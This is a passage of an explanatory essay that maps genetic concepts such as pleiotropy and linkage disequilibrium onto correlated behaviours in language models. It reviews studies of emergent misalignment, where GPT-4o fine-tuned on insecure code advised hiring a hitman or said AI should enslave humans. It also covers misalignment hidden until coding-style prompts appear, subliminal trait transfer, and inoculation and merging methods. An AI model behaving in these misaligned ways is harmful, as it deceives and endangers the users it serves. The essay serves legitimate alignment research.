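Both loci are pleiotropic, and a large enough study would detect all four effects, but reporting only this would mislead a breeder. LD accounts for 86% of the covariance, so the breeder could remove most of the correlation by letting the population mate at random.

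Estimating how much pleiotropy and LD each contribute to a correlation requires either a random mating experiment or knowing the size and direction of each effect and the LD between the loci. Researchers who test a single DNA change should therefore report its effect on each trait with a margin of error, not just whether it is pleiotropic. If the change raises trait 1 by 1 unit and its effect on trait 2 is between −0.02 and 0.02 units, it could still be pleiotropic in the strict sense, but it could explain only a very small part of a strong correlation.

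## What corresponds to genes, recombination and populations in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT have billions of them. These models have measurable traits, such as how often they refuse requests or flatter users, and training that changes one trait often changes others. Two traits may share a mechanism, meaning a parameter, direction or component that changes both when altered, or they may only have occurred together in the training data or in the models that researchers compared.

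### Training, weights and directions

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word of an enormous amount of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates the small change to each weight that would have improved the predictions, and applies it. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, mostly with example conversations, until the model responds like a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model, usually on far fewer examples.

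A model processes text by converting it into long lists of numbers called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of possible activations. For example, French text shifts the activations one way and English text another. Researchers call these concepts features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain that a model can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so changing the activations along one slightly changes other features too.

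### Matching the terms

| Genetic term | Nearest counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Locus | A weight, or a direction in the activations | One weight rarely has a recognizable effect, and directions overlap |
| Allele | The value of a weight | Weights vary continuously |
| Mutation | A change to the weights | Training picks changes for their effect, and makes many at once |
| Trait | A measured behaviour | The result depends on the prompts and the scoring |
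| Population | A set of models, or a set of training examples | Models don't interbreed, and examples are not organisms |
| Recombination | Merging models, or remixing training data | It happens only if a developer does it |
| G matrix | A table of how behaviours vary together | It changes with the choice of models and the training method |

Loci are the hardest to match. A locus is in the same place in every cow, but the thousandth weight in one model has no particular relation to the thousandth weight in another, because training starts from random values. Weights are comparable only between models that share a starting point. Directions in activation space are easier to interpret, but researchers have to find them first, and different methods can divide the same activations into different features.

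A fine-tuned model resembles an artificially selected line more than a single mutant, because fine-tuning makes the changes that improve performance on the training examples, whereas mutations occur whether or not they are useful. If two of the model's behaviours have changed, the same weight changes may have caused both, or different weight changes may have caused each.

Most models also have only one parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) represents descent as a tree with a pre-trained model at the root, in which every fine-tuned model has exactly one parent. This is clonal reproduction, so no recombination breaks up associations between traits. An exception is merging, which *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) describes as averaging the weights of several parent models. But averaging is a poor substitute for recombination. A gamete receives one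 allele or the other intact, while a merge of weights 0 and 1 gives 0.5. Merging a model that shows two behaviours with one that shows neither may simply weaken both. (Remixing the training data is a closer counterpart.)

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) built something close to a G matrix. They raised each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or power-seeking, in three models and measured how the other traits changed. On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the target trait. Three underlying factors explained about half of the variance and recurred in all three models.

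Unlike a G matrix, the table is not symmetric. A covariance is the same in both directions, so equal selection on either of two traits should change the other by the same amount. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models on example answers, the effect of raising trait A on trait B only weakly predicted the effect of raising B on A (a rank correlation of 0.18). The examples may explain part of the asymmetry, because an answer written to display one trait usually contains hints of others. Each experiment also ran only once, so some of the asymmetry could be noise.

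### Co-occurrence in the data and across models

The formula for D applies directly to features that occur in the same training texts. If 10% of passages mention December, 5% mention Christmas and 3% mention both, D is 0.03 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.025. Developers can bring D to zero by choosing different passages.

Traits can also co-occur across models, but how they correlate depends heavily on which models are sampled. *BenchScope* (2026) compared scores on a mathematics test and a test of reasoning about stories. The correlation was about 0.5 across 4,576 models, partly because larger models tend to do better on both tests. It was negative in a selected subset of 188 models, and remained negative after adjusting for size. Mixing different groups of models can thus create or hide a correlation, much as mixing two populations creates LD between unlinked loci.

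Common ancestry is one reason models resemble each other. Developers fine-tune the same base models, train on much of the same web text and copy each other's methods. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces how models inherit traits through family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Models' behaviour also reflects their ancestry. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree from differences in how models respond, and the tree largely matched their known history.

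Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among three wrong answers would give 33%, but even unrelated models would agree more often than that because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong answer attracts 70% of the errors and the other two attract 15% each, unrelated models will agree 0.7² + 2 × 0.15², or about 54%, of the time.

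Comparing different pairs of models is more informative. In a second data set with 349 models, the average agreement was 42%. Other things equal, it was 7.6 percentage points higher for models with the same base architecture and 6.6 points higher for models from the same company. A Google model and a Writer model agreed on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed, so known ancestry is only part of the explanation.

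Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' mistakes as the baseline to account for tempting wrong answers. They measured how well two models' responses compress together, which reflects similarities in wording and structure. Among 38 models, pairs whose responses were less similar by this measure shared fewer wrong answers in each of the ten groups of tests. The association was modest, averaging −0.22 after adjusting for similarity of meaning and for ability.

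The baseline matters even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. It defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Since the models face the same outcomes, their errors would correlate even if their forecasts were unrelated. Suppose half the events happen and each model's forecasts vary at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each model's error then has a variance of 0.29, with 0.25 from the shared outcome and 0.04 from its own forecasts, so the correlation is 0.25/0.29 = 0.86. We therefore can't infer much from the reported correlations about whether the models have a common source of error.

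Models can also give similar answers because they were asked the same question, just as cows can be alike because they eat the same feed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a claim that language models give strikingly uniform answers to open-ended prompts. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas passed the original study's threshold for similarity because they answered the same prompt. The original study's own pairs passed two to three times as often, so some uniformity remained after accounting for the shared prompt.

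### Traits that spread through generated text

Models can acquire traits from models that are not their parents. One way this happens is called subliminal learning. Researchers give a "teacher" model a preference for some animal and have it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers can pick up the preference, although no animal appears in them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how this depends on the relationship between the two models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. The table gives their results for small models from the Pythia family. A run counts as successful if the student's preference exceeded that of every control.

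| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

In Pythia, the preference transferred more strongly between more closely related models, but some transfer occurred between models with different starting weights. In OLMo, another model family, transfer was again strongest within the same model, but it was no stronger between models that shared only their starting weights than between models that shared neither starting weights nor training texts.

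*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that trains a small set of added weights, and reports that the effect disappears when all the weights can change. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer in one small Pythia model with all the weights changing. The effect may depend on the training settings, but it is still a reason not to assume that a family tree records everything a model has inherited.

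### How learning creates shared mechanisms

Training can turn co-occurrence in the data into a shared mechanism in a neural network's weights, but in genetics, LD alone never merges two loci into one. Even if radish plants usually inherit an allele that lengthens the filaments together with one that lengthens the corolla tube, the first allele does not start to lengthen the tube too.

Suppose a small network must record whether each of two words appears in a passage, but can store only one number. Each word appears in half of the passages and D is 0.15, as in the earlier two-locus example, so the correlation between the words is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. Assume that the network uses the same weights to store and recover the words, with no further processing. If it stores only one word, it loses half of the total variation. If both words share a direction, it loses (1 − 0.6)/2, or 20%. Training will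 therefore favour sharing, and any change to the shared direction will affect the output for both words. If the words were independent, sharing would also lose 50%, so it would have no advantage. With room for two numbers, the network could store the words separately and lose nothing.

Prieto and colleagues observed this on a larger scale. They trained networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. When the networks had to compress each record into only 200 numbers, they gave words from the same subject area similar directions. The clusters weakened when the networks could use 800 numbers, but returned when the researchers penalized large weights, as developers commonly do when training language models. The direction for "December" helped to recover "Christmas", so altering it would affect both words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes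 the geometry of model representations* (2026) also derives the arrangement of word representations from how often words occur together.

These networks are much simpler than a language model, and co-occurrence is only one reason for sharing. In 1,200 small training runs, *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found that two features more often used opposite ends of the same direction when they rarely appeared together. The proportion rose from 5% to 48% as the overlap fell, but reducing the overlap also changed how common each feature was.

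Training can therefore turn a co-occurrence between two behaviours into a shared mechanism. For example, two features that only co-occur in the data before pre-training may share a direction in the model afterwards. Rebalancing the data before training might prevent this, but rebalancing it afterwards has no effect unless the developers train the model again.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the original experiment in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each followed by a response whose code contained a security flaw that the response did not mention. In one, the code copied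 a file as requested but then let every user of the computer modify it.

The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and for coherence. According to the article's supplement, the researchers excluded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for agreement with human values.

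The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of the selected questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some answers recommended hiring a hitman or said that AI should enslave humans. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Three comparison groups of models did not show similar misalignment. The first was trained on secure code, which makes it unlikely that fine-tuning on any code has this effect. This control matters because Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning one model on many different traits tended to move it back toward its base model, whatever the target. The second group was trained to comply with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching.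 Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as the code itself.

They also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and found misaligned answers. The link between insecure code and other bad behaviour can therefore arise without post-training, either in pre-training or in the fine-tuning itself. The exact rates of misalignment are uncertain because this model answered everything in code, and some answers were both insecure code and misaligned.

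### Four explanations

| Explanation | Genetic counterpart | When the link arises |
|---|---|---|
| An existing feature drives both behaviours | Pleiotropy through a common factor | Before fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning changes a separate mechanism for each behaviour | Separate loci that change in the same selected line | During fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning builds a new shared mechanism | None | During fine-tuning |
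| One bad behaviour prompts the next | Vertical pleiotropy | During a conversation |

The first explanation is the most popular. In the 2026 essay *The persona selection model*, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah propose that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters and that later training changes which of them it imitates as the assistant. Someone who secretly inserts security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so training a model on examples of this makes it more likely to imitate a malicious character. Writing the flaws is not evidence of malice if the user asked for them.

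*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that could push the original model toward misalignment. The pre-training texts that activated it most were quotes from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models. Strengthening one such feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. This is good evidence that such features can cause misaligned answers, but showing a shared mechanism would also require that the same feature affect the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

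If this explanation is right, the shared mechanism probably began as co-occurrence in the pre-training data, where villains do many kinds of bad things. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same content did.

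The second explanation is hard to rule out because the insecure-code examples combine two features, flawed code and disregard for the user's interests, and training could change a separate mechanism for each. When users ask for the flaws, the code is still flawed but no longer shows disregard for their interests. This comparison separates the two features in the data, but its result fits both the first and second explanations.

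*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's activations in fairly similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated questions. This favours a shared mechanism but can't show whether that mechanism existed before fine-tuning. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that misaligned models gave harmful answers inconsistently, which fits poorly with the idea of a single stable persona. Marks, Lindsey and Olah's version of the idea allows for a mixture of personas that varies with context, which makes it compatible with this finding but also harder to test.

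The fourth explanation does not require the model's weights to change. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of harmful advice into the prompt of a Gemini model and then asked unrelated questions. When the same text appeared as documents to consult, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the advice appeared as earlier answers to continue. Several other models showed no such difference.

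This can't explain the main result for GPT-4o, because Betley and colleagues asked their questions without any insecure code earlier in the conversation. It could still operate within a single answer, where a bad first sentence makes a bad second one more likely. They found more misalignment when they asked for answers in the form of Python code, and starting an answer in code might have prompted the rest. Their own explanation is that misalignment is stronger when the format resembles the training examples.

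## Neural-network counterparts of recombination and fine mapping

The closest counterpart of the random mating test is to change which features occur together in a language model's training data, train again, and see whether two behaviours still go together. The counterpart of fine mapping is to trace the behaviours to particular training examples or parts of the model. The results are harder to interpret than in genetics, because training on features that occur together can create a shared mechanism, and further training may remove it.

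### Remixing the training data

Suppose half of the 10,000 examples in a training set use formal language, half ask for computer code, and the two features agree in 95% of the examples. Then 4,750 examples have both features, 4,750 have neither, 250 have only the first and 250 have only the second. D is 0.475 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the correlation between the features is 0.225/0.25 = 0.9. A developer can reduce D to zero by keeping only 250 examples of each of the four kinds, which discards 90% of the data, or by including each example that has only one feature 19 times.

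This takes one step, whereas recombination needs several generations even for unlinked loci. But it requires examples in which the features don't match, and if there are none, someone has to write them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) did this for a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In the original data, the words "nobody is" predicted the answer with a probability of 1.00. In a test set with examples written by a language model, the probability was 0.50.

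Developers can use balanced data in two ways, which answer different questions:

| Experiment | If the behaviours separate | If they stay together |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | The co-occurrence caused the coupling | Something else caused it, such as other data or the network's design |
| Train the finished model further | More training can undo the coupling | The coupling outlasts the co-occurrence, or the training was too short |

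Even if the behaviours separate after training on balanced data, the original model, trained on correlated data, may have used one mechanism for both. Recombination doesn't change what an allele does, but balanced data may lead a network to build two mechanisms instead of one.

An older study of images includes both kinds of experiment. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained networks to compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it. When an object's size strongly predicted the viewing angle, the networks mixed size and angle in the same numbers. The average entanglement score for this pair was 0.38, compared with 0.09 for other pairs of features. The size-angle score was 0.08 in networks trained on images where the two were independent, so the correlation in the training images had caused the mixing.

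The researchers then used 100 labelled images to convert the mixed numbers into separate estimates of size and angle. This lowered the score to 0.17, and using 10,000 labelled images lowered it only to 0.15. The correction did not change the network, so the network must already have contained most of the information needed to tell the features apart.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) is an early example of correcting an already trained model. The method retrains only a classifier's last layer on a small balanced dataset, so that the classifier stops relying on misleading cues, such as grass in photographs of cows. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it could help, but the classifiers remained susceptible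 to such cues.

For language models, "from scratch" usually means starting from the model before fine-tuning, because pre-training is expensive. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with the data of Tülu 3, an open model. About 250 of its training examples contain questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and answers that reject those premises. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

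The researchers retrained models with different numbers of false and true premises in this format. Removing false premises or adding true ones made the models deny fewer true facts, while they still rejected over 90% of false premises. Much of the problem therefore arose because the question format occurred together with false premises. Leaving out a larger dataset that taught the model to contradict users also reduced the denials, so that dataset contributed too.

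### Why adding harmless data is not enough

Developers have also tried to suppress emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, by adding harmless examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless examples after training on insecure code suppressed it completely. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that it can return when a prompt resembles the original training data. They asked fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o the usual unrelated questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

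| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

The formula for D helps explain the first two rows. In the first mixture, 20% of the examples contain code, and all of that code is insecure. D between code and harm is 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.16, and the correlation is 0.16/(0.20 × 0.80) = 1. If all the data were insecure code, D would be zero, because neither feature would vary. Adding harmless chat therefore creates a perfect correlation, so the model can learn to misbehave only when the context looks like code. Developers could weaken the correlation by adding secure code. To remove it completely, they would also need to add harmful answers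 in ordinary conversations, which would defeat the purpose.

The third row is more encouraging because later training on harmless data removed almost all of the misalignment, even with the coding prompt.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is meant to separate two behaviours without changing how often they co-occur in the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model learns both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

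The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed, but they gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions than models trained without it.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. This is roughly like breeding plants after a hormone spray has already made them all tall. A breeder who selects tall plants with many flowers will then change the allele frequencies for flower number but hardly those for height.

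Small changes in the instruction's wording can matter. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention them failed. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that an instruction tends to work better if it strongly elicits the unwanted behaviour before training. According to an Anthropic blog post, this relationship is noisy, and longer training sometimes weakens the effect. It can also be hard to find an instruction that elicits the behaviour at all. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), models often failed to misbehave when told to, perhaps because they refused harmful requests, and asking them to play a villain worked better.

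Inoculation shows that a model can express one behaviour without the other, but it doesn't show that the two have separate mechanisms, because the model may have learned when to use a shared one. The unwanted trait can also come back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with harmless data. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those answers. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models almost never called themselves Hitler without the instruction but nearly always did with it. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the behaviour back in some models.

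Two other studies from 2026 found similar problems. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* used an invented word as the cue during an earlier stage of training, and prompts that negated the cue often still triggered misalignment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt, and that similarity in wording was a weaker predictor.

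A few examples that show one trait without the other make the separation more reliable. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied six pairs of traits, such as answering in French and writing in capitals. Only 5% of the examples showed the wanted trait alone. The researchers repeated these until they made up a quarter of the training data, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and inoculated the rest. For all six pairs, the unwanted trait appeared less often than after standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the same examples but inoculating all of them helped less.

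These examples are a bit like recombinants in a cross, since they are rare but show that the traits can occur separately. Identifying them correctly matters, because the unwanted trait appeared more often when the researchers mixed examples with both traits into the supposedly clean ones.

### Merging models

Merging is the most literal counterpart of recombination, because it combines the weights of two models. In its simplest form, developers fine-tune two copies of one model and average the changes to each weight:

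ΔW = (1 − λ)ΔW₁ + λΔW₂

ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the changes in the two parents, and λ is the second parent's share. Unlike recombination, averaging dilutes both parents' changes. It can also take into account what the weights do. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that give priority to weights thought to be important for safety.

Blocks of weights also depend on each other much more than the loci in the additive model do. Suppose two networks each multiply their input by one weight and then by another. The first has weights of 1 and 4 and the second has weights of 4 and 1, so both multiply the input by 4. Swapping their second weights gives offspring that multiply it by 1 and by 16, and averaging both weights gives one that multiplies it by 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, so none of the offspring behave like the parents.

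In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights). One adapter was trained on bad medical advice and another on risky financial advice, and each made the model broadly misaligned. Merges of these two kept 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment, whatever the mixture. Equal merges with a harmless adapter kept almost none.

Broad misalignment also faded faster than the narrow behaviour. In one model, a merge with 40% of a harmless adapter kept 37% of the bad medical advice but only 10% of the broad misalignment. The difference was significant in 22 of 28 comparisons and was never significant in the opposite direction. A developer who checks a merged model only for broad misalignment could therefore miss the narrow harm.

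Finding only one of the behaviours in a merged model doesn't show that they have separate mechanisms. Suppose one direction causes both behaviours and has a strength of 1 in the misaligned parent. If bad medical advice appears above a strength of 0.5 but broad misalignment only above 0.7, a merge with a strength of 0.6 will show only the bad medical advice. Finding both behaviours in a merge of two misaligned parents isn't evidence of a shared mechanism either, because averaging keeps most of what the parents have in common.

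Exchanging intact blocks would be more informative, for example by taking the changes in some layers from one parent and the rest from the other. If some exchanges remove only the first behaviour and others remove only the second, the behaviours depend on at least partly different weights. If the two behaviours always survive or disappear together, they may share a mechanism, but two separate mechanisms that each need most of the blocks would give the same result.

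### Tracing behaviours to training examples

AI researchers can also look for the source of a trait in the training data, much as geneticists look for it in the genome. Murray and colleagues search for training answers that resemble an odd behaviour, then check what the prompts for those answers have in common. When Tülu 3 wrote computer code that nobody had asked for, the search linked this behaviour to formal language in the prompts. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of these uses are in a single coding dataset. Like a peak in a genome scan, this link is only an association, and testing whether it is causal requires changing the data and retraining the model.

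Other methods rank training examples by their estimated contribution to a behaviour, then check the ranking by retraining without the top or bottom examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) both apply this to emergent misalignment. The second paper found that its rankings could identify data that led to more or less misalignment, but could not explain why the data had that effect. Advice tended to have more influence when it was more wrong and more assertive, but filtering by those qualities worked less well than filtering by estimated influence. The most influential examples also differed from model to model.

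Similar examples cause a problem like that of neighbouring variants in LD. If 500 examples teach the same thing, removing any one of them changes little, even though the group matters a great deal. A more basic limit is that an example can strengthen two behaviours through separate mechanisms. Tracing both behaviours to the same examples therefore explains where the coupling came from, but doesn't show whether the model uses one mechanism for both.

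### Looking inside misaligned models

Researchers have to look inside the model to find a shared mechanism. A component that is active during both behaviours is like a QTL peak shared by two traits. The component could cause both behaviours, only one, or neither. Researchers can test this by replacing the component's output and measuring both behaviours again, which is the counterpart of allele replacement.

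*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* went from the first kind of evidence to the second. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then strengthened or weakened these one by one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, including the toxic persona feature. Weakening these ten features reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, and Vetter and colleagues got the same result in open models.

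Strengthening a feature can push it far beyond its normal range, much as destroying a gene can have effects that no natural allele has. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, avoided this by giving parts of a fine-tuned model the output they would have had before fine-tuning. They studied attention heads, components that carry information between words, in three models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. In each model they ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the activations in a direction associated with misalignment. Three heads were in the top five in all three models. They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads:

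| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones. The test used only nine prompts, but the drops were large, especially in the last two models. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. Taking their output from another misaligned model restored 59% to 119% of their effect on how strongly a model preferred misaligned answers.

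This is good evidence that different kinds of bad advice lead to broad misalignment through some of the same components. As with the toxic persona feature, showing that the narrow behaviour shares this mechanism would require an effect on that behaviour too.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a model read the same answers after the speaker was described as reckless and after the speaker was described as cautious, and compared the activations. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, which were similar in four unrelated subject areas. These directions existed before the model was fine-tuned on bad advice, as the persona explanation predicts. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour and reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions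 did not change broad misalignment.

This is the strongest evidence so far that the two behaviours share a mechanism, but it comes from a single model. The removed set also contains several directions, so one could matter for the narrow behaviour and another for the broad one, like two genes in the same QTL. Nadaf removed the directions during training, so the result shows that the model needs them to learn both behaviours, but the finished model may not need them to produce both. Three attempts to remove the misalignment by editing the trained model's weights failed.

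### No counterpart of the DNA letter

Fine mapping can in principle end at a single DNA letter, but activations have no such natural unit. Suppose moving one unit along direction u changes only behaviour 1, and moving one unit along v, at right angles to u, changes only behaviour 2. We could describe the same activations with the directions (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Moving one unit along either of these changes both behaviours, each by about 0.7 times as much as u or v does, so both directions look pleiotropic even though the model is the same. Geneticists can't mix variants this way, because half of one DNA letter plus half of another is not a possible mutation.

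Researchers therefore look for directions that match recognizable concepts, but these directions often overlap. If the cosine of the angle between two directions is 0.3, moving the activations five units along one also moves them 1.5 units along the other. More data can help researchers measure this overlap but can't remove it from the model.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how much this matters with sentences labelled for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features from sparse autoencoders were associated with only one concept, but strengthening the best feature for one concept often changed others too. For one type of autoencoder, the average effect on the intended concept was about 0.3 times the combined effect on the unrelated ones.

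The features did not interact, however, since strengthening two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Two components can therefore work independently and still each affect several behaviours, just as two loci with purely additive effects can both be pleiotropic. To show that two behaviours are separate, it is not enough to map which components belong to each. Researchers also have to change each component and measure both behaviours.

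## Neural-network counterparts of mutation and selection

Researchers can imitate mutation by adding small random numbers to a model's weights. They make many noisy copies of one trained model, score two behaviours in each copy and check whether the scores change together. Like mutation-accumulation lines, the copies start out identical, and the changes occur whether or not they are useful. The copies aren't trained on new data, so features that occur together in such data can't create the correlation. However, pre-training may already have produced a shared mechanism because features occurred together in its data, so the test can show what two behaviours share now but not how they came to share it.

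The counterpart of selecting against a correlation is to train one behaviour up while holding another fixed.

### The covariance that noise produces

Let f₁ and f₂ be a model's scores for two behaviours. The gradient g₁ lists how much f₁ changes per unit of change in each weight, and g₂ does the same for f₂. Now add an independent random number εᵢ to each weight, with mean zero and variance σ². If the changes are small:

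Δf₁ ≈ Σ g₁ᵢεᵢ and Δf₂ ≈ Σ g₂ᵢεᵢ

Multiplying the two sums gives terms of the form g₁ᵢg₂ⱼεᵢεⱼ. If i and j are different weights, εᵢεⱼ averages zero. If they are the same weight, it averages σ². Hence:

Cov(Δf₁, Δf₂) = σ² Σ g₁ᵢg₂ᵢ = σ² g₁·g₂

By the same argument, the variances are σ²|g₁|² and σ²|g₂|². Dividing the covariance by the square root of their product gives the mutational correlation:

r = g₁·g₂ / (|g₁||g₂|) = cos φ

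Here φ is the angle between the gradients. The covariance has the same form as the pleiotropic part of the genetic covariance, with weights in place of loci and σ² in place of 2pq. It has no LD part because the random changes are independent.

For example, if two behaviours depend on two weights and have gradients of (2, 1) and (1, 2), the correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. If the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, −2), the correlation is zero, although both weights affect both behaviours.

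The result depends on giving every weight the same amount of noise. In the second example, quadrupling the variance of the noise in the first weight raises the correlation from zero to 0.51. Equal noise isn't a neutral choice, because networks with different weights can compute the same function, as in the earlier example of merging, yet have different gradients.

Researchers can find the cosine without noisy copies because training software already calculates gradients, but they need a score that changes smoothly with the weights. One candidate is the change in how probable a misaligned answer is relative to an aligned one, which Haseeb and Tahir measured. This relative probability rose for nine of ten held-out pairs of answers in each of their three misaligned models.

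### When the approximation fails

The derivation treats each score as a linear function of the weights, which holds only for small changes. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested how small the changes must be on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights. At places in a text where noise changed the model's top choice for the next word or word fragment, they counted how often the linear approximation gave the same new choice.

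| Standard deviation of the noise (σ) | Changed choices that the approximation reproduced |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

These figures compare choices after the same preceding text. When a model writes freely, one changed word alters the context for every later word, so the errors can grow.

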